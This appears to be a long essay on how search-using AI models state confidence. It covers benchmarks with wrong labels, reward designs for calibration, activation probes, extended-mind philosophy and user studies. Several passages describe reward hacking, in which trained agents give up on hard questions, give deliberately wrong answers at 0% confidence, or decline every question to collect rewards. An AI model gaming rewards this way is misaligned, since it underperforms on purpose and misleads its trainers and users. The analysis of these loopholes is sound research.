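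A tool-using AI would need to know what might help resolve its uncertainty, and models have been poor at this. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built a test of 650 questions in which the obstacle was a missing document, an ambiguous question or the model's own limited ability. The model had to decide whether to search, ask the user or reason further. The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4o 49%, while a model that always searched would have scored about 38%.

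GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of those where a document was missing. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the retrieved document covers London, and the model asks whether the user meant London. The question was clear and the search had failed, so the model should have searched again. Newer models may well do better, but a bare "60%" can be unhelpful even if it is calibrated, because the user can't tell from it whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The assistant may not be able to distinguish these cases either.

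### When the benchmark is wrong

Most tests of answer confidence compare each answer with a label, the answer the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The label is a proxy for what is true, and it can be wrong or out of date.

Park and Lee give the example of a question from the Natural Questions benchmark about how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The model had one document giving 15 members as of June 2018 and another giving 14 as of May 2017. It answered 15, the more recent figure, but the benchmark's reference answer was 14. The question doesn't mention a date, and OPEC's membership has changed again since.

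Another of their examples, from TriviaQA, asks for the largest city in Ohio. The model wrongly answered Cincinnati, but the label, Cleveland, is also wrong, because Columbus has had a larger population for decades. Under that label, an agent that found a current page and answered "Columbus, 99%" would count as badly overconfident. Joren and colleagues likewise found that some apparent errors on questions with sufficient context came from disagreements between the source and the label.

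Even a few bad labels can distort a calibration test. Suppose an agent is 97% confident in each answer and is right 97% of the time, but a random 5% of the labels are wrong. Only about 92% of its answers will match the labels (0.97 × 0.95), so it will look overconfident by about five percentage points. This matters most for the best agents, whose real errors may be rarer than the errors in the labels.

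Out-of-date labels also bias comparisons between answering from memory and searching. A model that answers from old training text will often agree with an old label, while an agent that reads a current page will disagree with it. The test will then understate how much searching improves accuracy, and may make the agent seem to become overconfident when its confidence was justified.

A benchmark with correct labels can also fail to show whether agents notice that a page is old. Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, and average accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 71.4% to 71.1%. Most of those questions evidently concerned facts that hadn't changed in seven years. An agent that never checked a page's date would lose almost no accuracy on them, but could be wrong about many of the officeholders, prices and records that people look up because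 they change.

Adding a date to each question would remove some of these problems, since "How many members did OPEC have in May 2017?" has a stable answer. Evaluators can also recheck labels, but they should include a sample of the answers marked right. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will correct the labels that wrongly lowered the agent's score but miss the cases where an out-of-date answer matched an out-of-date label.

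## Training a model to state confidence after a search

A prompt can leave unclear what a confidence figure refers to, as Kale's prompts did, but training can make this specific. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on how closely a stated confidence matches the correctness of a particular answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that this answer is right, given everything in its input at that moment.

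If a trainer scores an agent's stated confidence against the correctness of its final, searched answer, the agent does best by reporting its confidence in that answer, even when the developer asks how well it remembers the fact. Without such training, the number may not be a probability of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether models' confidence reports are estimates of correctness and concluded that they follow the model's commitment to its answer more closely.

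The table gives the best figure to report in the federation example, depending on which answer the trainer grades and when the agent writes its confidence. Where a cell has three figures, they apply, in order, when the agent finds a page naming A, a page naming B or no relevant page.

| Answer the trainer grades | Confidence written before searching | Confidence written after searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
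| The name recalled from memory | 0.60 (memory confidence) | 0.97, 0.07 or 0.60 |
| The answer given after searching | 0.88 (look-up confidence) | 0.97, 0.93 or 0.60 (answer confidence) |

The top right cell is the probability, after the agent has read the page, that A, the name it first recalled, is right. Trainers of search agents usually grade only the final answer and have the agent write its confidence last, so they train answer confidence.

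### The Brier reward

Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward.

Xuan and colleagues adapted this method to agents that search. If the agent states confidence q, its reward is

R = 1[correct] − λ(q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

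p − λ[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = p. Honest reporting is therefore best for any positive λ, and it gives an average reward of p − λp(1 − p).

The choice of λ affects how much the agent gains from finding right answers. At λ = 1, a right answer stated at 0% earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer stated at 0%. An agent that has a chance p of being right and states it honestly has an expected reward of p², so raising its chance on a hard question from zero to 20% gains it only 0.04. At λ = 1/3, the same improvement gains it about 0.15. With λ above 1, an honest attempt can have a negative expected reward. At λ = 2, an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.12, so the agent would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% and earn zero.

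*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same loophole for a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the agent's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

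Training the answer and the confidence separately should remove a model's incentive to answer wrongly on purpose to earn the calibration reward. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agents reason, call tools and answer in one segment of their output, then assess their reliability in another. The calibration reward applies only to the assessment.

### The margin-separated reward

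Xuan and colleagues also designed a reward that keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1, and a wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is at most 0. The expected reward is

p[1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)] − (1 − p)β₂q².

Its derivative is zero when pβ₁(1 − q) = (1 − p)β₂q, so the best report is

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

Unless the agent is certain, the confidence report that maximizes its expected reward equals p, its chance of being right, only if β₁ = β₂. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, an agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by reporting 33%. It would report 60% as 43%, and 97% as 94%. The chess club needs more than 95% confidence to engrave the trophy, so a report of 94% would lead it to leave the trophy blank, even though the agent's actual 97% chance of being right is high enough.

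The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by β₁/β₂, so the distortion leaves the AUROC unchanged, and anyone who knows β₁ and β₂ can undo it. In the preprint, Xuan and colleagues say only that both values are positive. They write in the checklist for the published version that the hyperparameter values are partly in appendices, which the preprint lacks. So the preprint doesn't show whether the trained agents had an incentive to report true probabilities.

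If the two values both equal β, the new reward is (1 + β) times the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). The constant factor hardly matters because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains. With β = 1/2, λ is 1/3, a setting that Xuan and colleagues tested separately.

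The paper concludes that strictly separating the rewards for right and wrong answers is essential. But the Brier reward at λ = 1/3 already separates them, since a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. Separation could explain why both rewards preserved accuracy better than the Brier reward at λ = 1, but not why one did slightly better than the other.

### What the trained agents reported

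Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on those benchmarks and on SimpleQA-verified, the 1,000 short questions mentioned earlier, which they had not used in training. These are the SimpleQA-verified results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
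| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.702 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.763 |

The margin-separated reward cut ECE by up to 68% without reducing accuracy. The smallest reduction was 23%, for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. AUROC rose for every model on every benchmark, so the agents had learned to do more than lower all their confidence scores.

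At λ = 1, calibration was nearly perfect, but the agent lost more than a third of its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. An agent that gives up on hard questions can easily tell that those answers are wrong.

ECE and the Brier score are almost identical in the last three rows. This happens when an agent states only 0% or 100% confidence, because each wrong answer given 100% and each right answer given 0% then adds the same amount to both scores. If the agent trained with the margin-separated reward did this, its scores imply that it gave 100% to about a quarter of its answers and 0% to the rest. Of the answers given 100%, 84% would have been right, compared with 20% of those given 0%. Its stated confidence would then be useful for choosing which answers to check, but not as a probability.

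If β₁ = β₂, the reward formula gives 84% and 20% a higher reward than 100% and 0%, but an agent may never learn this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* points out that such training learns only from the confidence values the model produces. If the model never states 84%, training can't show that 84% would get a higher reward.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the agents with live web search, without retraining them.

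| Model | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, margin-separated reward | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, margin-separated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.825 | 0.765 |

Calibration improved for all three models, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. AUROC fell for two of them, but their Brier scores still improved, most clearly for Qwen3-4B (from 0.140 to 0.073). AUROC depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so a right answer at 98% and a wrong one at 97% count as much as a pair with a wide gap. Stated confidence can therefore become more useful even when AUROC falls.

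An agent that learns answer confidence also learns how reliable its sources were during training, and sources elsewhere may be more or less reliable. Suppose the federation agent trained on pages that were 95% reliable and was then given pages that were 70% reliable. After a page naming A, it would still state 97% confidence, although the right figure would be 78%. The move to live search was an easier test than this, because live pages made the answers much more accurate. All the search questions had short answers, and it isn't clear whether the results would hold for larger models or for long reports, where one figure has to cover many claims.

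Trainers can also reward forecasts made near the start of a task, which are closer to look-up confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent and four Brier-type rewards. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while the success rate was about 6%, counting every step separately. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from learning that success was rare. The agent also became somewhat better at predicting which attempts would fail. Its AUROC in the early steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only correct formatting.

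### Learning from worked examples

*NOVA* trains models to imitate good replies instead of rewarding them for their own. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote three rules for these replies. The first, already described, is to fall back on memory for both the answer and the confidence when passages contradict one another. The second is to do the same when no passage helps. The third is to ignore irrelevant passages that come with a useful one.

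To make the examples, the researchers took HotpotQA questions and added passages that called for one of the rules. The model being trained wrote several replies to each question. In each reply, it judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages together pointed to one answer, then gave its own answer and confidence. The researchers kept the replies in which the model judged the passages correctly and applied the rules. From these, they chose the reply with the lowest Brier score for each question, which left about 2,000 examples.

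Across four models and four benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the judgements about passages left ECE at 0.41, so the judgements seem to matter. *NOVA* also reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.30 with passages from a real retriever. The models were small, and the questions had short answers.

*NOVA* trains a model to state answer confidence when the passages are useful and memory confidence when they conflict or don't help. The two are usually about the same when the passages don't help, but they can differ a lot when the passages conflict, for example when two independent pages outweigh a third.

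Another problem is that the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the reply with the lowest Brier score. If A turned out to be right, they would choose "A, 90%" over "A, 60%", even if the model's evidence justified only 60%. Training on these examples may therefore make the model's stated confidence too extreme, although calibration improved overall.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Some methods train an agent to decline to answer instead of stating a probability. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding correctness alone made a search agent less willing to say "I don't know". On a small test, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of questions the agent declined fell from 19% to 4%.

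During training, *BAPO* has the agent attempt each question eight times. If no attempt is right, it treats the question as beyond the agent's limit and gives each "I don't know" a reward of 0.5. An agent could exploit this by declining every time, since no attempt would then be right and all eight would get the reward. Early in training, *BAPO* therefore gives this reward only if the agent declines less than 5% of the time. Later, it gives the reward only on questions where the attempts produce few different answers. These safeguards cut the share of questions a 3-billion-parameter agent declined from 35% to 17% and raised the share it got right from 38% to 45%.

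Training a 7-billion-parameter agent with *BAPO*, rather than on correctness alone, raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 51.7% to 57.8%. Accuracy on all questions fell only from 51.7% to 50.5%. The agent trained on correctness alone failed about 77% of the questions that the *BAPO* agent declined. The experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they don't show how well *BAPO* works on the live web.

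Whether this agent says "I don't know" depends on two of the three quantities, answer confidence and look-up confidence. Let p be answer confidence, the probability that the current answer is right, and let L be the probability that each of the other seven attempts is right. L is look-up confidence provided those attempts don't decline. Leaving aside partial credit and the safeguards, answering earns p on average, while declining earns 0.5(1 − L)⁷.

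Suppose half of all attempts at a question succeed, but in this attempt the agent's search found nothing, leaving it only a 5% chance of guessing right. Declining would earn about 0.004 and guessing would earn 0.05 on average, so the agent gets more reward by guessing. This reward trains the agent to decline questions it would rarely answer correctly however often it searched, but doesn't reliably train it to decline after one bad search, even though the user sees only that search's result.

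### Reading success from a model's activations

A probe can estimate confidence without asking the model for a figure. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested probes on three models that ran shell commands, queried databases or wrote Python. One probe averages the model's activations at the end of each action, reduces them to 64 numbers and uses these to estimate the probability that the task succeeded. A second method tracks how the activations change from step to step.

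On database tasks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the action probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for a score based on token probabilities. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The token score often had a lower ECE. In one case its ECE was 0.002 but its AUROC was 0.52, so it gave little information beyond the agent's overall success rate.

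These methods estimate the chance of success given the whole run, which corresponds to answer confidence. They don't train the agent to report that estimate, so the agent could still write "95%" when the probe gives 40%. Mammen and colleagues didn't test search agents, which rarely get feedback as clear as an error message.

### Training two figures at once

None of these methods trains a model to state two of the three quantities separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state two confidences, but one is in its reasoning and the other is in its answer. *AdaSearch* trains the model to make a yes-or-no judgement about its memory before the search, but not to state a probability afterwards.

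*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) gets both memory confidence and answer confidence, but only by prompting. The model first gives an answer and a confidence without any retrieved text, then gives both again after each retrieval. In every prompt, confidence means the probability that the answer is factually correct given the question and the evidence, so only the contents of the input change.

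A trainer could use the same sequence, having the agent write a name from memory with a confidence figure, search, and then write its final answer with a second figure. The trainer would grade both answers and apply a separate Brier penalty to each figure. Before searching, the agent could also state how likely its final answer is to be right. Scoring that forecast by whether the final answer was right would train look-up confidence with almost no extra computation.

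The trainer would also have to reward correct recall or keep the calibration reward away from the recalled answer. Otherwise the agent could write down a wrong name on purpose and state 0%. The trainer would need to grade each figure separately, too. If one figure, written before the search, were scored equally against the recalled answer and the final one, the agent in the federation example would score best by reporting 74%, halfway between the 60% chance that its memory is right and the 88% chance that its final answer will be.

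## Whether knowledge within reach counts as the agent's own

Memory confidence covers only what a model can answer from its weights. This boundary is natural for an engineer, who can switch the search tool off. But some philosophers argue that a person may already believe a fact they can reliably look up. If so, an assistant that could find the name of the federation's chair in two seconds might be entitled to say "I know who it is" before looking.

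### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

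Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because they think it needlessly complicates the explanation of his walk. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto relies on his notebook as constantly as Inga relies on her memory.

The example relies on what philosophers call the parity principle. If something outside the head does what we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers apply this to Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit.

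Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs. Two copies of a language model can match even more closely, because their weights can be identical. If one copy's document store lists A as chair and the other's lists B, then by the same reasoning the copies could have different beliefs before either retrieves anything.

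Not all knowledge within reach counts as the agent's own. Clark and Chalmers count what is in Otto's notebook because he rarely acts on a relevant matter without checking it, can get at the information easily, and accepts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they doubt that this is necessary.

| Condition | Web search | Private document store | Text already in the input |
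| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always there and normally consulted | Only if the assistant searches whenever a search is relevant | Yes, if the system retrieves before every answer | Yes, for as long as the text stays in the input |
| Easy to get at | Yes for a fact that one query finds, no for one that takes dozens | Usually, if the retriever picks the right passage | Yes |
| Accepted automatically | It shouldn't be, since pages are often old or wrong | Reasonable if somebody keeps the store accurate | Depends on who supplied the text |
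| Endorsed in the past (disputed) | No | Yes for notes the assistant wrote itself | Yes for its own earlier conclusions, no for a newly fetched page |

Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria unless the user was unusually skilled, reliant and trusting, but that some files on a person's own computer might pass. Searching has since become much quicker, which makes information easier to access but doesn't give users more reason to trust it. An assistant's closest equivalent to Otto's notebook is a file of notes that it writes for itself and reads before each reply.

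The conditions can favour an agent that is less discerning about when to search. Search-R1, which searched on every question, consults the web as consistently as Otto consults his notebook, and more consistently than an agent that searches only when its memory is doubtful.

The same is true of automatic acceptance. Clark's later version of this condition requires that the information seem about as trustworthy as a memory and that the agent not usually scrutinize it. The federation assistant trusts a page at 95% and its own recall at 60%, so the page easily meets the first requirement. If the assistant never checked the page's date, the web would come closer to counting as part of its mind, but the assistant could then be 97% confident that last year's chair still holds the post.

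Text in the input raises a different problem. Clark and Chalmers ask, without answering, whether people believe what is on the page in front of them before they read it. A language model processes all the text in its input before it writes the first word of a reply, so in a sense it has already read everything. But it doesn't have to accept what it has read. The assistant must take a planted page naming B into account when stating answer confidence, but that doesn't mean it believes B is the chair.

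### Using a tool without owning what it holds

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" The answer they attribute to Clark is that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but aren't part of the muscles.

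Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of words in a notebook, doesn't come from social convention. They add that the brain handles information by different principles from those of any tool or any combination of brain and tool.

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that much of the disagreement is a failure of communication. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, goes further and denies that there is a fallacy. A nerve isn't part of a muscle, but both are parts of a neuromuscular system. The dispute is about how to decide what belongs to a cognitive system. Extended-mind theorists decide by looking at how the parts work together, and calling that a fallacy assumes that they are wrong.

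Piredda also argues that the notebook's lack of underived meaning doesn't exclude it from Otto's cognitive process. Adams and Aizawa allow that parts of such a process may lack underived meaning, and Otto's brain can supply it. The brain's special principles don't exclude the notebook either, because an animal whose memory had a very different capacity from ours would still have a memory.

Piredda's reply to the charge of fallacy seems to succeed. But even someone who counts both the weights and the web as the AI's memory would want to know which one an answer came from, because the two sources go wrong in different ways.

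Another worry is that people with phones would know almost everything. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss responds that we should be stricter about what counts as a belief. A belief must play its usual part in explaining what someone does, and Wikforss argues that this requires more than meeting Clark and Chalmers' conditions.

Unlike Otto, who has only his notebook, an assistant can have a memory that conflicts with its sources. Suppose the federation's page names B as chair, but the assistant addresses an invitation to A without searching. The belief that B is the chair can't explain why it wrote to A. The name on the page doesn't influence what the assistant does until the assistant reads it.

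### Who deserves the credit

Many epistemologists hold that knowledge is a kind of achievement, so saying that someone knows something partly credits them with getting it right through their own abilities. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, examines how this idea applies when tools help someone get it right.

Wheeler borrows a case from Aizawa about a chemistry student called Otis. Otis skips his classes, copies the textbook onto small cards, secretly reads them during the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, he replies that the cards were part of his memory, so he knew all the answers before he walked in. Aizawa sides with the tutor, because the exam was meant to test abilities other than the ones Otis used.

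Wheeler finds the case inconclusive. Otis had only just made the cards, while Otto has built his life around his notebook. If Otis had relied on his cards for years, he would have a better appeal. Even then, an examiner could reasonably want to know what he could do without them. Someone testing a model's unaided recall has the same reason to forbid tools, whichever theory of the mind is right.

Krist Vaesen uses a different case to argue that knowledge doesn't always require credit. Sissi inspects baggage at an airport. Her new scanner sometimes shows fake weapons to keep her alert, which helps her spot a real gun that she would probably have missed before. Vaesen says that she knows the gun is there, but that the credit belongs to the scanner or to whoever installed it. Wheeler replies that this depends on whether the scanner is part of an extended Sissi. If it is, she earns the credit.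 If it is only an aid, the case shows at most that people sometimes deserve no credit for what they know with outside help.

Ordinary look-ups are less puzzling, as in Wheeler's example of a person who uses a phone to check a source they know to be reliable. They can deserve credit even if the phone isn't part of their mind, because they still use their own perception and judgement. An assistant that words a good query, notices that a list is three years old and finds a newer one could likewise earn credit. Before it searches, it hasn't yet achieved anything to earn credit for. On this view, it may know how to find the chair's name, which is what look-up confidence measures, without knowing the name.

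Duncan Pritchard accepts that knowledge can extend into devices but sets a stricter test. The device must become integrated into the knower's "cognitive character", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*. *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* adds that, for Pritchard, the belief must come from the agent's own ability and the agent must take responsibility for it. The chapter argues that these requirements cause difficulties when another knower extends someone's mind. Other people write most web pages, so an assistant that accepts a page's claims seems to be taking someone's word rather than remembering.

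The Calvisius Sabinus of Wheeler's title was a rich Roman with a terrible memory. He bought slaves, had them memorise poetry and believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that knowledge must belong to the knower, but had the wrong kind of ownership in mind. The right kind depends on how well a resource works together with the rest of the person's thinking. Paying for a search service therefore doesn't make the contents of the web part of what an assistant knows.

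### A wider boundary or a wrong prediction

The idea of the extended mind allows a more charitable reading of the experiments in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching the Internet. Some of them may have been counting the web as part of "my knowledge". If the information they could reach really was theirs, the higher rating reflected where they drew the boundary of their knowledge rather than a mistake.

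This reading works best for vague questions such as "How good is your memory?", which doesn't specify whether a phone counts. It works much less well when people rate their understanding of something they have never looked up. Lew and Flanagin cite a study in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better if they were told that the web contained an explanation of it, even though the researchers had invented the phenomenon. These people had never consulted or endorsed the supposed explanation, so it fails nearly every condition that Otto's notebook meets.

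A wrong prediction about performance without the tool is still wrong wherever we draw the line between the agent and its tools. Ward's participants expected higher scores on a quiz they would take without Google, but they didn't get them. Levy describes related evidence that people rate their ability to answer questions without the Internet higher when they have access to it.

Clark and Chalmers would agree, since they say that removing the external part of such a system makes it less capable, just as removing part of the brain would. The extended-mind theory therefore explains why Otto would be wrong to expect to find the museum after losing his notebook.

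In the experiment by Ferguson and colleagues, however, people said "don't know" slightly more often when they had access to the web. Clark and Chalmers say that information counts less clearly as part of someone's beliefs if they sometimes answer relevant questions with "I don't know" instead of consulting it. By this test, people in the experiment were treating the web as a place to look things up, not as part of their memory.

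### Evidence one could have but doesn't

Suppose the web is not part of the assistant's mind, and the assistant says "A, 60%" when one quick search would probably settle who the chair is. Is there anything wrong with the 60%?

Evidentialists don't count knowledge within reach as the agent's own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, they hold that a person is justified in believing something at a given time if and only if the evidence they have at that time supports it. *Robust Justification* quotes a stronger statement by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, which implies that two people with the same evidence are always equally justified, even if one of them could have learned more with a click. On this view, 60% is the right figure for the assistant to state because that is what its evidence supports.

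The usual objection is that this excuses people too easily. Imagine that the club secretary believes A is the chair and deletes an email from the federation headed "Election result" without reading it. The secretary now has no more evidence for B than before. An evidentialist can partly answer the objection, because the heading is itself evidence that the chair may have changed, so the secretary should become less confident that A is the chair. But the secretary also seems to have done something wrong by deleting the email, and becoming less confident doesn't correct that.

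Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that we have a duty to seek more evidence about any proposition we aren't certain of. This duty would be very demanding for an assistant. If a page naming A as the answer left it 97% confident, it would still have to keep searching, and the same would be true after the next page.

Mark Nelson defends the opposite extreme, that there are no positive epistemic duties, because any experience supports endlessly many beliefs and nobody has a duty to form all of them. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, accepts that we may never have a duty to add a particular belief, but proposes that we still have positive duties, something like what Kant called imperfect duties. Charity is an example, since a person should help others but has some choice about whom and when. A thinker could similarly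 have a duty to gather evidence without having to investigate everything. An assistant has less choice than a private thinker, because the user has already picked the question.

Sanford Goldberg argues that whether people should have known something depends on what others can legitimately expect of them. Patients can expect a doctor to keep up with important research. If the doctor misses a major finding, a belief that the finding undermines may be unjustified, even though the doctor's own evidence supports that belief. On this approach, an assistant that a company offers as a research tool may be at fault for answering from memory. But if the user has switched search off, nobody can legitimately expect the assistant to have read the federation's page.

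Suppose a company saves on search fees by selling an assistant that answers everything from memory and states its confidence with perfect calibration. An evidentialist would find nothing wrong with those confidence levels. But Hall and Johnson would fault the assistant for not searching, and on Goldberg's approach it would be at fault if its users were entitled to expect a search.

However, none of them gives a better figure before the search. Some philosophers hold that a belief should fit the evidence available to a person, whether or not they have collected it. The right figure for A would then depend on which name the federation's page gives. The assistant can't tell that until it looks, so in practice the rule amounts to advice to search first.

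It therefore makes sense to judge an assistant's stated confidence separately from its decision to stop searching. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* takes this approach, keeping the evidentialist account of justified belief and adding a separate duty to acquire evidence. If a search is clearly worthwhile, an assistant that stops at 60% without running it has stated the correct confidence but made a poor decision.

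McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists who accept a duty to believe well must also accept some duties to inquire, on plausible accounts of what it is to have evidence. It is harder to say what evidence an assistant has. It has the evidence on a page in its input but not the evidence on a website it hasn't visited. A file in its own document store, one automatic step away, resembles something a person knows but hasn't yet called to mind. If the store counts as evidence the assistant has, even an evidentialist can fault the assistant for stating 60% confidence while ignoring it.

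Good's theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only that a free search helps, on average, someone who has a decision to make. *Justified Closure of Inquiry* points out that people can properly close a question merely because its answer no longer matters to them. If the chess club cancels its trophy, the assistant can stay 60% confident about who the chair is without searching further.

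### The model or the whole system

Clark and Chalmers conclude that if Otto's beliefs extend into his notebook, then so does Otto, as a combination of a human being and the things he relies on. Similarly, "I" in an assistant's reply might refer to just the model, which a developer can run with or without tools, or to the whole system, including the program that sends the queries, the document store and perhaps the search engine.

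In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher reject the charge of fallacy, but hold that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meaningful activity within it. A company can correct a wrong entry in its own document store, but it can't correct the web. That would be a reason to count the store as part of the speaker and leave the web out. The reason isn't conclusive, because the company is taking the responsibility here, and it is unclear whether an assistant can take any.

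The meaning of "I don't know" depends on what counts as the speaker. Suppose a user asks who chairs the federation, and the assistant says "I don't know" without looking anything up. If the speaker is only the model, this can be true, and the user should tell it to search. If the speaker includes a document store that names B, the reply is like Otto saying he doesn't know where the museum is while his notebook is in his pocket. If the speaker also includes web search, the assistant isn't yet in a position to say "I don't know", because it hasn't checked most of what counts as its own knowledge.

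The user learns much more from the same words when they follow a thorough search that found nothing. The model still can't recall the name, and the pages it can reach don't supply it either, so asking the assistant to search again would probably be a waste of time.

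## How to word the report, and what listeners take it to mean

"I don't know" tells a user more after a thorough search, but only if the user knows that the assistant searched. Users can also misread a percentage if they don't know what it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked passers-by in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast. Many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region, and New York was the only city where most people gave the forecasters' meaning.

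### What users think the figure is about

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, come closest to asking the same question about AI. In March 2025 they interviewed eight Americans who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a medical chat with confidence labels and percentages. All eight thought it important to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between readings during their interviews.

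Only the reading about the chance of being right matches answer confidence. An answer that follows its source exactly can still be wrong if the source is three years out of date, and "already verified" describes something the assistant did, not a probability. Eight interviews, three of them with people under 18, can show that these readings exist but not how common they are. No published study seems to have asked users whether they think the figure describes the model's memory, its chance of finding the answer or the answer it gave.

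In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some participants saw hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). When asked afterwards when and why the system expressed uncertainty, most people thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found nothing or had found conflicting answers. Many of them therefore took the hedge to be about the results of a search.

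More people blamed the system's own limitations after first-person hedges (20.7%) than after impersonal ones (7.4%). By a rough calculation, that gap is larger than chance would usually produce. More people blamed conflicting sources or a hard question after impersonal hedges (51.5% against 41.3%), but that difference could easily be chance. A user who reads "I'm not sure who chairs the federation" may therefore try another assistant, while one who reads "The sources disagree about who chairs the federation" may make a phone call. A few people had less useful theories, such as that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

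### How far the wording moves people

Users respond strongly to phrases of certainty, whatever they think the phrases refer to. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", even though that phrase doesn't express a level of certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

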